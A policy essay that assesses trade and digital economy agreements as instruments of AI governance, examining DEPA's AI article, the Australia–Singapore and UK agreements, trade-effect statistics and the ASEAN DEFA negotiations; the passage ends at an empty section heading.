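# Free trade agreements and digital economy agreements as vehicles for AI governance: advantages and limits

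## Trade agreements, digital economy agreements and the case for using them to govern AI

Free trade agreements and digital economy agreements are treaties that set the terms of commerce between countries. Since 2019, when China and Mauritius signed one of the first trade agreements to mention artificial intelligence (AI), some governments have used them to set rules on AI. Most of the rules so far are promises to cooperate. A number of lawyers and economists think trade treaties could include firmer rules, and some consider these treaties the best instrument available while there is no global treaty on AI.

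### The two kinds of treaty

A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty in which two or more states cut tariffs and other trade barriers for one another, often with chapters on services, data and regulation. FTAs build on the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which set the general rules of trade for its members. Under the rule of most-favoured-nation treatment, a member that lowers a tariff for one member must lower it for all. An FTA departs from this rule because its parties give each other terms that other WTO members do not get. WTO law permits this on conditions. An agreement on goods must cover substantially all the trade between the parties (Article XXIV of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT), and an agreement on services must have substantial sectoral coverage (Article V of the General Agreement on Trade in Services, or GATS). Governments have used this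 exception heavily. The WTO's *Regional Trade Agreements Database* listed 383 regional trade agreements in force in June 2026, which include customs unions as well as FTAs.

A digital economy agreement (DEA) covers only digital matters, such as data flows, electronic payments, digital identity and AI. In *Digital Economy Agreements*, Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Mesmer (2025) counted ten DEAs concluded by November 2025, six of them in force. The United States and Japan signed the first in 2019. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a more influential one, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), in 2020.

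Those two stand alone. The other eight attach to an FTA, and most amend it, usually by replacing its old chapter on electronic commerce. This affects enforcement, because a DEA that amends an FTA becomes part of it and so falls under the FTA's general exceptions and, where it applies, its dispute settlement chapter.

The link also matters under WTO law, because a treaty covering only digital matters would struggle to meet the coverage tests for a free trade area. The EU and Singapore stated in their 2025 digital trade agreement that it and their existing FTA together form the free trade area that GATT and GATS allow. DEPA is not linked to an FTA, and its parties affirm that their rights and obligations under the WTO agreements continue.

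Whether either kind of treaty can make a government do anything depends on the wording. A binding commitment is worded as an obligation ("shall", "shall not"), and another party can take a breach to dispute settlement, where a panel judges whether the treaty has been broken, unless the treaty excludes this. A best-endeavour commitment is a promise to try, cooperate or promote, and in practice nobody can enforce it. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large Pacific FTA, includes a binding commitment that each party "shall allow" businesses to send data across borders. On AI, the DEPA parties agreed only to endeavour to promote ethical frameworks. A commitment can contain "shall" and still be best-endeavour, since a government that "shall endeavour" to do something must try but need not succeed. Some DEAs also come with memoranda of understanding, which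 create no legal obligations.

How much binding trade law on AI exists depends on what counts as an AI provision. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel found 537 "AI-related" provisions in 137 trade agreements and classed 60 per cent of them as enforceable. Their count includes anything that affects trade in AI, such as customs duties on electronic transmissions, data protection and trade secrets. Agreements that mention AI by name are much rarer. In *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval, officials at the United Nations' economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, counted 16 as of January 2025, about 2.5 per cent of all trade agreements, and described them as limited in scope and enforceability.

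Sisto and van der Marel also found that binding provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade in the sectors that use AI most, and non-binding ones with about 12 per cent more. Exporters may therefore lose little from soft wording. Trade figures cannot show whether such wording leads any government to supervise AI better.

### What AI governance has to achieve

The aims of AI governance range from ordinary consumer protection to the prevention of catastrophe. Joshua Meltzer's (2023) report for the Brookings Institution, *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, covers risks nearer the consumer protection end: systems that discriminate, leak personal data, produce falsehoods or help criminals write better phishing emails. It also describes an accountability problem. When one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a use that the first did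 not foresee, neither can easily assess the whole risk, and regulators have to decide who is liable. Common technical standards would help with much of this by sparing developers from testing the same product under different rules in every market.

The two gravest dangers are weaponised AI and loss of control over a frontier model. Weaponised AI is AI that a state or other actor uses to attack, whether in weapons, in cyberattacks or in making weapons of mass destruction. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists measures that governing such models might require: risk assessments before developers begin a training run, tighter cybersecurity and vetting of staff, usage reports, audits of data centres, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic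 Energy Agency to monitor compliance. Most of these measures have to work before any harm occurs, and several require inspectors with access to the sites.

Global diplomacy has so far led to few binding rules on AI. The AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi between 2023 and 2026 produced declarations and, at Seoul, voluntary commitments on frontier safety, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

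*Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, by the Indian lawyers Kushe and Mugdha (2025), started from this gap. They argued that a global AI treaty is "improbable, if not impossible" because the United States regulates AI through the market, the EU through rights and China through the state. They saw no alternative at the WTO, where a single member can block a group of others from adding new digital rules. They concluded that FTAs are for now "the only viable mechanism" to harmonise AI regulation and make trade in AI predictable and lawful. They expected bilateral practice to help prepare for multilateral rules, not to replace them.

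Two months later, in February 2026, the United States and China were among the more than eighty states and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. This does little to weaken the argument, since a declaration imposes no duties. A more serious problem is that FTAs avoid the deadlock between the great powers mainly by leaving out one or more of them. Willing partners can agree on product rules this way, but they gain less protection from dangers that begin in countries outside the agreement. Kushe and Mugdha claimed that FTAs were viable for harmonised regulation and lawful trade, which is a narrower aim than safety.

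### Four advantages

Supporters first want trade treaties to provide legally binding commitments on AI. Kushe and Mugdha complained that the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the G20 are non-binding and "largely aspirational". Meltzer proposed that bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, which can move quickly and experiment, continue to develop principles, and that trade agreements then turn the results into commitments. Kushe and Mugdha accepted that negotiators often choose soft wording because they have no precedent or consensus to build on. They wanted each "shall endeavor" clause to come with a timetable for replacing it with a binding one. They also wanted a standing committee under the treaty with power to update its technical annexes.

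The EU has one of the world's most demanding AI laws, the AI Act, but Sekine (2024) observed in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the EU does not promote AI governance through its FTAs or DEAs. Its newer treaties support this observation. According to Burri and colleagues, the agreement with Singapore mentions AI only in an article on cooperation, and the one with South Korea has no AI provision.

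Trade agreements also give governments something to offer in return. An FTA covers many sectors at once, so a state can accept a duty it dislikes in one field for a benefit in another, a practice that economists call issue linkage. Kushe and Mugdha listed benefits that would appeal to countries with young AI industries:

- anonymised, high-quality datasets and testing tools from more advanced partners;
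- predictable and affordable access to computing power;
- advance notice of export controls on chips, except in urgent cases of national security;
- simpler customs treatment for AI hardware, with checks on its end use.

This advantage belongs to FTAs far more than to DEAs. Burri and colleagues pointed out that DEA negotiators work in isolation from the rest of trade policy and have no sugar quotas to exchange for rules on paperless trading. They counted this as a strength, and it probably explains why DEAs cover so many new topics and why governments conclude them quickly. But it also leaves negotiators little to offer in return for a commitment that the other side is reluctant to make. FTAs and DEAs therefore do not share all the advantages that supporters tend to list together.

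Even when a commitment carries a reward, someone must judge whether a party has kept it. Kushe and Mugdha noted that AI governance has no global dispute settlement process, whereas trade has had one for decades. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) presents the WTO's binding procedure as a model for transparent, impartial and enforceable dispute resolution in AI governance, and credits it with making trade efficient, fair and orderly. This praise is generous, given that WTO adjudication has been in crisis for years. However, FTAs have their own panels, which do not depend on the WTO's.

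The remaining advantage is that FTAs let a few governments experiment with new rules. Kushe and Mugdha called them "laboratories of AI governance", in which two or three governments can try a rule that 160 would never accept. DEPA shows how this might work. It is divided into modules, and a state can join the whole agreement or copy single modules into other treaties. South Korea completed its accession in 2024, Peru had substantially finished its talks by January 2026, and China and Canada began the process in 2022. The rules can also be strengthened later. A protocol in force since March 2024 made DEPA's provisions on cross-border data flows and the location of computing facilities subject to dispute settlement, from which the original agreement had excluded them.

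On this view, soft wording is a stage in a rule's development. TradeExperettes' *Quick Win No. 1*, a policy brief in favour of DEPA, calls it "a feature, not a bug", arguing that binding rules would be premature in some areas. *Regulating artificial intelligence through digital trade agreements* (Mishra, 2022) also argues for flexible cooperation, and says that trade law and AI regulation need not conflict if trade organisations become more pragmatic. There is evidence that the agreements produce new rules. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* compares 12 agreements from 2019 to 2023 and reports substantial innovation, though most of the commitments are soft. It identifies Singapore as the main source of new rules, including those on AI governance.

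It is doubtful how far this is "bottom-up". Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, scored the AI-relevant clauses of 16 agreements among 50 countries, with higher scores for firmer wording and more prominent placement. Topics spread from treaty to treaty faster than legal force did, and a small group of countries supplied the templates that most of the others adopted. A clause that Singapore tried as an experiment may reach a later signatory as standard text. Companies also have a stake in the templates. Jones (2023), in *Digital disruption*, described governments and technology firms as competing to set the rules. Burri and colleagues, who generally favour DEAs, judged it too early to tell whether the agreements have any real effect in practice, or whether they reduce or increase the fragmentation of digital rules.

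### What Meltzer would add, and where he stops

Meltzer's report is the most detailed plan for putting AI governance into trade agreements, and it takes most of its mechanisms from existing WTO law. Google.org and IBM helped fund the Brookings programme behind it, but its proposals would impose duties on AI developers as well as open markets to them.

Meltzer's first proposal builds on the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which obliges members to base their product regulations on international standards and to justify any departure. The agreement applies only to goods, but companies often deliver AI as a service over the internet. Meltzer would extend the duty to AI services and presume that a regulation that follows the international standard complies with the trade agreement.

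Meltzer himself saw a weakness in this approach. Governments may set aside an international standard they find unfit for their purpose, and with AI they often will. The existing international standard on AI risk management helps an organisation check its systems against its own policies. The EU's AI Act requires risk management that protects people's fundamental rights, and European standards bodies may well decide that the international standard does not meet this requirement. Meltzer proposed that governments consult openly on domestic standards and give written reasons for each decision, so that trading partners can tell a real local need from protectionism.

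The second device comes from food safety law. Under the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, governments must base their measures on a risk assessment and may not restrict trade more than they need to, but each decides for itself how much risk to accept. An AI version would require governments to specify and assess the risks they regulate against, base their rules on that assessment, and explain any rule stricter than their own chosen level of safety requires. Treaties could name a common method, and Meltzer suggested the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These duties would apply to governments that regulate AI, but would not by themselves require other governments to start regulating it.

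He also wanted mutual recognition of audits. The AI Act requires outside bodies to assess some high-risk systems before sale, and an exporter could face a similar examination in each market. Under a mutual recognition agreement, the parties would agree on who qualifies as an auditor and what counts as an audit report, and each would accept the other's results. This would cut costs and make auditing more practical for regulators who lack the staff to do it all at home. Each party would also depend on the quality of the other's auditors.

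The boldest proposal, from Meltzer, is to write the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI into trade agreements, as steps that every developer of such models agrees to take. The code grew out of voluntary promises that large technology companies made at the White House that July, including promises to publish their safety procedures and share information about emerging risks. Meltzer's proposal would make the code's voluntary provisions on disclosure and risk management binding. Trade agreements would then reach the conduct of companies that build frontier models, but they would still bind only states, and each state would have to impose the code on its own firms.

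Meltzer's analysis left out AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match those of people, "particularly when it comes to superhuman AI". It also left out national security uses of AI and the cybersecurity problems that go with them. He wrote that other forums were discussing these issues, and that trade agreements, the G7 and the US–EU Trade and Technology Council "may not be well suited" to them. (A comma in his sentence allows another reading, in which only the G7 and the Council are unsuited. The wider reading fits the rest of the report better, since none of the commitments he proposed is directed at alignment or military AI.) He gave no reasons for this limit, and the boundary is not clear-cut. The risks he did cover include a model that explains how to build a bomb, which overlaps with weaponised AI if the bomb is large enough.

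The four advantages and Meltzer's limit can each be tested against particular treaties and disputes. The test cases for formal commitments are the AI articles of 2020 to 2022, which were the first treaty provisions to deal with AI by name, and source-code clauses. Unlike the AI articles, source-code clauses are binding, and they forbid governments from demanding access to software source code as a condition of sale or import. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations tests whether rules spread from small groups to a region. The US reciprocal trade agreements of 2025 and 2026, which tie tariff relief to technology commitments, test the bundling of incentives, and disputes under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement test enforcement. Security exceptions and an EU clause on weapons of mass destruction show how far trade law covers weaponised AI,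 and a hypothetical breach involving an escaped frontier model shows how far it covers loss of control. Finally, under a proposal for an international AI organisation backed by import restrictions, trade penalties could enforce rules that governments make elsewhere.

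## The first AI articles, 2020 to 2022: formal commitments that are mostly not enforceable

Between June 2020 and February 2022, governments signed four agreements that became the models for later treaty language on AI: DEPA, the Australia–Singapore DEA, the UK–Singapore DEA and the New Zealand–UK FTA. All four are full treaties, but they require very little on AI, mostly because of the verbs the negotiators chose. Gaps in dispute settlement matter much less.

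### Article 8.2 of DEPA

The AI article in the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (DEPA), as published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, has four paragraphs. In the first two, which create no duties, the parties "recognise" that AI is spreading and that ethical and governance frameworks for it matter, and "acknowledge" the benefits of aligning those frameworks internationally. The last two do create duties. The parties "shall endeavour to promote" the adoption of ethics and governance frameworks that support trustworthy, safe and responsible use of AI. When they adopt such frameworks, they must also endeavour to consider internationally recognised principles, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values.

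This wording weakens the duty in several ways. A government only has to try to promote a framework, which is less than enacting one. The article doesn't specify who should adopt the framework or what it should contain. A government could probably comply by publishing a voluntary guide for companies and recommending it at conferences. The article also doesn't define AI or safe use, and it doesn't cover testing, incident reports or the duties of developers.

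DEPA sets much firmer rules on other subjects. Customs authorities must have procedures that, in normal circumstances, release express parcels within six hours of receiving the paperwork. Each party "shall base" its electronic invoicing measures on international standards where such standards exist, which is a stricter duty than it has to follow international standards on AI. A reasonable explanation is that usable standards for electronic invoices existed in 2020, while AI governance had many principles but few technical standards.

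One might expect the parties to have shielded the AI article from dispute settlement as well. They did not. The original treaty has an annex listing four provisions to which dispute settlement does not apply: equal treatment of digital products, products that use cryptography, cross-border data transfers and the location of computing facilities. Article 8.2 is not on the list, so another party could in principle take a complaint about it to arbitration. A further annex records that the four listed provisions create no rights or obligations under DEPA at all. Some of them have the hardest wording in the treaty, such as "No Party shall accord less favourable treatment" to another party's digital products. The negotiators thus kept arbitrators away from rules that they could easily have applied, and left them one that gives them almost nothing to apply. (The 2024 protocol changed this for data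 transfers and computing facilities.)

If a party did nothing about AI and another party complained, an arbitral tribunal might well find a breach, because even a promise to try is binding. The losing government would then have a reasonable period to comply, and a short published statement of principles might be enough. If it still refused, and the two sides could not agree on compensation, the complaining party could suspend benefits "of equivalent effect". It would first have to look within the same subject matter, which for AI means its own soft promises, and withdrawing those would not harm the other side. It could move to another subject if the circumstances were serious enough, but DEPA has no schedule of tariff cuts to withdraw. Someone would also have to estimate how much trade was lost because the ethics framework was missing.

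Two further provisions limit what the article could do for safety. DEPA does not cover services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, which excludes much of a government's own use of AI. It also does not require a party to disclose information if doing so would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. A Chilean regulator could ask Singapore for its test results on a commercial model, but DEPA would not require Singapore to share them if disclosure would harm the developer in this way.

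### Australia, Singapore and the two UK agreements

Australia and Singapore signed their agreement on 6 August 2020. As the text of DFAT's *Australia-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* shows (DFAT is Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade), it replaced the electronic commerce chapter of their 2003 FTA with a new chapter on the digital economy. Article 31 of that chapter, which DFAT's *Digital Economy* reproduces, has a stronger verb than anything in DEPA's AI article. The parties "shall cooperate" in three ways:

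- sharing research and industry practices on AI and its governance;
- promoting and sustaining the responsible use of AI by businesses and the community;
- encouraging commercial opportunities and collaboration among researchers, academics and industry.

The parties again "shall endeavour" to collaborate through international forums on governance frameworks, and to take recognised principles into consideration when developing them.

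The commitment is worded "shall cooperate", without "endeavour", so refusing to share anything could be a breach. But the parties cooperate "in accordance with their respective relevant policies", which lets each government decide how much to do. The third item is more about promoting exports than oversight. In the consolidated FTA published by DFAT, dispute settlement covers the parties' rights and obligations under the whole agreement unless it provides otherwise, and Article 31 contains no exclusion. As with DEPA, a complaint looks possible but hard to win on any important issue.

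Specialists would class both articles as soft. The TAPED database, an inventory of digital trade provisions that Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller maintain, classifies "shall endeavour" as non-binding despite the "shall". According to Sisto and van der Marel, who used the database, it also generally classifies cooperation clauses as non-binding unless the treaty explicitly obliges the parties to cooperate in certain areas within a defined framework and timeframe. Article 31 names areas but sets no timeframe.

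Australia and Singapore made firmer commitments elsewhere in the same chapter. Under Article 23, neither may prohibit or restrict cross-border data transfers for business, except for a legitimate public policy objective and only as far as that objective requires. The chapter's rule on source code, discussed in the next sections, is similarly firm. Both rules limit how governments may regulate, while the softer AI provisions commit them to take action. A tribunal can check fairly easily whether a government has imposed a ban it agreed not to impose. It is harder to judge whether a government has kept a promise to promote responsible use, because the treaty does not specify how much promotion is enough.

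The UK signed its two agreements within days of each other in February 2022. According to the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*, the one with Singapore replaces the electronic commerce section of the existing UK–Singapore FTA and forms an integral part of that treaty. Its AI article, 8.61-R, also covers other emerging technologies. Because the article is part of the FTA, the FTA's dispute settlement chapter applies to it unless the parties have provided otherwise. The article again covers governance frameworks and cooperation, and does not require either government to put a specific safeguard in place.

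The New Zealand–UK agreement differs from the other three because it is a complete new FTA that cuts tariffs on goods and includes AI as a subject of cooperation in digital trade. Its negotiators could offer concessions on other issues in exchange for firmer duties on AI, which DEA negotiators usually cannot do. But this issue linkage produces a duty on AI only if a government wants one enough to make concessions for it. In 2022 neither government did, and both used their bargaining power on other things.

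Later agreements in the region follow a similar pattern. According to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025), the dedicated AI provisions have two things in common: the parties recognise the growing importance and benefits of emerging technologies or AI, and they promote internationally aligned ways of governing them. The wording has since spread further, including to the negotiations for a digital agreement among South-East Asian states.

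### What a treaty adds to a soft promise

Even if an AI article only requires governments to try, putting it in a treaty adds things that a press release with the same wording would not, including procedural duties. In DEPA, these duties are considerably firmer than the AI article itself.

Each DEPA party must name an overall contact point within 60 days of the agreement's entry into force for it. A joint committee of government representatives had to meet within a year of entry into force, but has no fixed schedule after that. At each meeting, every party "shall report" on its plans and progress in implementing the agreement, so a government that has done nothing on AI may have to admit it to its partners. The committee cannot order a party to do more, because it decides by consensus and any party present can block a decision.

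The transparency rules may be more useful. DEPA parties must promptly publish their laws and regulations on matters the agreement covers, and when possible they must publish drafts and give others a reasonable opportunity to comment. If a government thinks a planned measure might materially affect the agreement's operation, it must notify the partners concerned as far as possible. It must also answer a partner's questions about a planned or existing measure. These rules apply to any AI law that affects digital trade. Meltzer's proposal that governments consult openly and explain their AI standards would go further, but the rules already provide part of what it calls for. They were designed for exporters, so they help a partner question an AI law it finds burdensome much more than they help a partner worried that no law exists.

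The Australia–Singapore chapter has looser procedures. The parties "shall seek opportunities to convene" a dialogue on the digital economy. Their duty on amendments to the chapter would be difficult to breach, because it only requires them to "consider discussing" amendments in any general review of the FTA, particularly if one of them has given a third party better terms in a later treaty.

Treaties are also supposed to last longer than the governments that sign them. DEPA entered into force only after signatories had completed their domestic legal procedures, and a party that wants to leave must give six months' written notice, so a change of government does not by itself end the party's obligations. The rest of the treaty protects the AI article more than the notice period does. A government that dislikes Article 8.2 would have to leave the whole of DEPA or persuade every other party to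 amend it. Article 31 is even more secure, since Australia could escape it only by renegotiating or abandoning its FTA with Singapore. But a government that has lost interest in AI governance has little reason to do any of this, because it can keep the article and do next to nothing under it.

Australia and Singapore show how soft and formal instruments work together. In March 2020, before they signed the DEA, the two governments concluded a memorandum of understanding on AI, which DFAT describes as developed in connection with the negotiation. DFAT's *Australia and Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* lists other memorandums on data innovation, electronic invoicing, electronic certificates for farm exports and imports, trade facilitation, personal data protection and digital identity. The DEA entered into force on 8 December 2020.

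Australia changed government in 2022, and on 16 December 2024 the new government's industry minister, Ed Husic, and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, signed a replacement. The *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, goes well beyond Article 31 on safety. It provides for the two countries to identify AI safety risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of those risks and how to reduce them, and arrange technical exchanges between their organisations working on AI safety. Other possible projects include making their AI evaluation tools compatible and mapping one country's governance frameworks onto the other's. The memorandum covers only civil uses of AI.

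None of this is legally binding, because the memorandum states that it is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. Each side pays its own costs unless they arrange otherwise, and neither can take disputes to international courts or tribunals. Most of the projects are listed only as what the cooperation "may include". Either side can end the memorandum with six months' notice, the same period as for leaving DEPA.

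So the most detailed safety cooperation linked to any of the four AI articles is in a document with less legal force than the article. Supporters of soft law can fairly call this a success because the trade relationship gave officials an occasion to work on AI, and the arrangement survived a change of government and grew to include safety. A sceptic would reply that the 2020 memorandum came before the treaty, that countries without a DEA also sign memoranda on AI, and that listing possible activities is not the same as testing a model or changing a law. The dates support the sceptic in that the two governments evidently did not need Article 31 to begin cooperating, although it may have helped them continue.

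### How many agreements cover AI

Published counts of AI provisions range from about a dozen and a half agreements to 137. Most of the difference comes from definitions.

The narrow count includes only agreements that mention AI by name. Sutthivana and colleagues found 16, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Global Issues reports that, of the 14 agreements involving Asia-Pacific countries, nine have provisions specifically on AI and five mention it only within broader cooperation. Similar figures are attributed to the WTO (2 per cent of agreements) and to TINA, a database run by the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific (18 agreements). The two extra agreements in the TINA figure could be due to a slightly later date or a broader definition of a mention.

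The percentages also depend on the total number of agreements counted. If 16 agreements are 2.5 per cent, the total must be about 640. The WTO listed 383 regional trade agreements in force in June 2026, and 16 would be about 4 per cent of those. The trend is therefore hard to judge from percentages, and comparing numbers of agreements is safer.

Khorana and Mahate also counted 16 agreements, but they looked for AI-relevant rules in five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government, the location of computing, and domestic data infrastructure. The match with the UN officials' number seems to be a coincidence.

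Sisto and van der Marel produced the widest count. They searched TAPED, which covered more than 430 agreements concluded between 2000 and 2022, for 22 types of provision that earlier economists had identified as relevant to AI. They found at least one in 137 agreements, about a third of the total. Only one of the 22 types deals with AI itself. The others include software patents and rules on electronic procurement, so the count can include agreements from the early 2000s whose negotiators never thought about AI.

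There is a case for this breadth, because AI developers need data, chips and legal protection for their software, and a rule on data flows may affect them more than an article on ethics. Li and Tanita's *AI-Related Disciplines* also studies data provisions alongside the specific AI ones. But the narrow count, minus the agreements that mention AI only in passing, is a better measure of how much of AI governance has entered trade law.

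### Trade gains from soft and binding provisions

The best quantitative evidence that soft wording has any effect comes from the same study by Sisto and van der Marel, which the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank in Brussels, published in October 2025. Trade theory generally predicts that only enforceable provisions increase trade, but governments have been adding unenforceable digital provisions faster than enforceable ones. The two economists wanted to know whether the unenforceable ones have any effect.

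They sorted the 537 provisions into five groups, then scored each pair of countries from 0 to 1 on how deeply its agreements covered them. They scored binding and non-binding provisions separately. The outcome was trade in goods and services from 2000 to 2020 in the sectors that use AI most. They chose these sectors using a 2021 European survey of firms, taking those at or above the median for the share of firms that used at least one of seven AI technologies.

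They then estimated a gravity model. In its basic form, this model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them: large economies trade more, distant ones less. The version in the study can be written as

X_ijt = exp(β₁·PTA_ijt + β₂·Depth_ijt + β₃·RTA_ijt + α_it + γ_jt + δ_ij + λ_ij·t) × ε_ijt

X is exports from country i to country j in year t. PTA is 1 if the two have an agreement with AI-related provisions and 0 if they do not, Depth is the score for those provisions, and RTA marks other trade agreements. α and γ control for everything about the exporter and the importer in a given year, including the size of their economies. δ controls for whatever stays constant between the two, such as distance or a common language, and λ controls for each pair's own steady trend. ε is the error. With these controls, β₂ measures whether a pair's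 trade rises above its own trend when its agreements get deeper.

For binding provisions, β₂ was 0.150 and β₁ was −0.026, which gives exp(0.150 − 0.026) = 1.132, or 13.2 per cent more trade. For non-binding provisions, the coefficients were 0.131 and −0.019, which gives 11.8 per cent more trade. Both calculations set Depth at 1, the top of the scale, so they apply to the deepest agreements, not the typical one. An agreement halfway up the binding scale would be associated with about 5 per cent more trade.

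The results differ by group:

| Group of provisions | Binding | Non-binding | Associated with more trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duties | 97 | 0 | Binding: yes |
| Data protection | 84 | 106 | Binding: yes. Non-binding: no clear effect |
| Data flows | 30 | 28 | Binding: no clear effect. Non-binding: yes, weakly |
| New data and AI issues | 13 | 51 | Binding: no clear effect. Non-binding: yes |
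| Intellectual property | 100 | 28 | No clear effect for either |

Sisto and van der Marel suggest that soft cooperation reduces friction between regulators in fields where rules are still forming, and that binding rules work best where most countries already agree. They advise governments to use soft tools first and add binding rules as norms mature. This fits the view that soft AI articles are an early stage of firmer commitments.

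Both main results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard. The study attributes this to its demanding controls. A second version of the model, which covers all sectors and weights them by their use of AI, produced stronger significance and a wider gap between binding provisions (about 13 per cent) and non-binding ones (8.5 per cent). Different kinds of provision also tend to appear together. Across country pairs, the scores for non-binding provisions on data flows and on new data and AI issues have a correlation of 0.91, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

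The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Sisto and van der Marel ran a placebo test, checking whether the depth of an agreement was associated with trade four years before it applied. A provision cannot work before it exists, so the test should find no association. They report none in the text, but their results table shows a positive association for binding provisions, significant at the same 10 per cent level as the main findings. Companies may have anticipated the agreements. Or countries whose trade in these sectors was already growing may have been the ones that signed deeper agreements, in which case some of the 13 per cent is not a gain from the provisions.

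Even if the result were solid, it would be about trade. The sample includes sectors such as chemicals, transport equipment and real estate, and only 7 per cent of real estate firms used any AI in 2021. Most of the provisions also concern subjects other than AI, with 473 of the 537 covering customs duties, data protection, data flows and intellectual property. The remaining 64 include every provision that mentions AI, along with others on competition policy, open government data and digital standards, and only 13 of the 64 are binding.

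The trade data end in 2020, too early to judge any of the four AI articles. By the end of that year, the Australia–Singapore agreement had been in force for just over three weeks, DEPA was not yet in force, and the UK had not signed either of its agreements.

Trade could even increase while oversight gets worse. If a treaty required governments to test powerful models before sale and hold back the dangerous ones, trade in AI services might fall, and the treaty would look like a failure in a gravity model. If another treaty led governments to drop useful safety checks, trade might rise. To find out whether soft AI articles affect governance, researchers would have to compare the laws that signatories and similar non-signatories later passed, the systems they tested and what they required of developers. They would also need to establish the direction of influence. Singapore published its Model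 AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, in 2019, the year before it signed DEPA, so in its case Article 8.2 described a policy the government already had.

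## The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement: rules that spread from small groups to a region

The members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed their Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. They include Singapore, which helped write three of the four early AI articles, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which have much weaker digital infrastructure. DEFA is therefore a good test of the claim that a whole region can adopt a rule that a few willing states tried first.

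### From Jakarta to Manila

ASEAN commissioned a study before it began negotiating. The study's public summary (ASEAN, 2024) describes eight months of workshops and presentations on the members' starting points, the gaps between them, "global best practices" and a set of core provisions. The members had therefore considered other countries' rules before they drafted their own.

In a statement adopted in Jakarta on 5 September 2023, the leaders of ASEAN (2023) set out a framework for the talks that divided the agreement into nine areas. The framework placed AI in the eighth, "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to set up mechanisms for regulators to cooperate on standards and regulations. ASEAN therefore treated AI as a subject for cooperation from the start and did not propose common safety requirements.

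Thailand led the negotiations. After 14 rounds, ASEAN (2025) announced their "substantial conclusion" on 24 October 2025, but in March 2026 a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that delegates were still negotiating several articles. Ministers meeting in Cebu on 7 May instructed their senior officials to settle the remaining issues, and the officials did so in Manila between 27 and 29 May, according to a statement ASEAN (2026) issued the next day. The talks took about 32 months.

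### An unpublished agreement

ASEAN does not appear to have published the text of DEFA by early December 2026. Civil society groups urged it to do so in September (Liang, 2026, *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*), and labour groups were still complaining about the lack of transparency the day after the signing (Daily Tribune, *DEFA* news page). The public therefore does not know the exact duties on AI, and official summaries give only an outline.

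ASEAN's statement of May 2026 lists "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" among the areas covered, along with digital identity, electronic payments and cybersecurity cooperation. It doesn't describe any duty on AI, and it doesn't mention source code, dispute settlement or a review of the agreement. Singapore's trade ministry said DEFA breaks new ground by addressing AI, financial technology and source code protection (Abu Hassan, 2026, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*). Singapore had agreed rules on all three subjects with other partners years earlier, though they may be new for ASEAN as a group.

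Forecasts from before the signing suggest that the AI provisions are soft. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, expected them to set out principles and focus on building members' capacity, because most members have no AI regulation to harmonise. It also expected a ban on forced disclosure of source code, with a national security exception that governments could invoke without facing a dispute. JETRO's forecast deserves some caution because it described the source-code rule as mirroring the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian FTA that only names source code as a topic for discussion.

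The digital rights group EngageMedia's page *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), written before the signing, describes an AI chapter that encourages members to align with the voluntary ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024). However, the only treaty document the page lists is the 2023 negotiating framework, so its description may reflect expectations more than the signed wording.

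Source code divided the members during the talks. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA), describes some of the differences: Indonesia has requirements for public procurement, Malaysia allows access in criminal investigations, and Thailand protects code through trade secret law. Civil society groups feared that DEFA would stop regulators from auditing algorithms for bias, a concern set out in FMA's *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement*. Without the text, nobody outside the governments can check whether the negotiators met that concern.

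The best indication of how DEFA will handle disputes is the treaty it replaces, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which ASEAN (2019) adopted in Hanoi. Under that agreement, disputes go to ASEAN's general dispute settlement procedure, except those about its article on cooperation. If DEFA keeps this approach and still classes its AI provisions as cooperation, no member could bring a complaint about them. They would then be slightly weaker in law than DEPA's AI article, which is open to arbitration.

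ASEAN's dispute settlement procedure may do little to deter breaches, even of the binding parts. When the Philippines challenged Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes in 2008, it took the case to the WTO, although ASEAN had agreed on its own procedure four years earlier.

### Entry into force and different speeds

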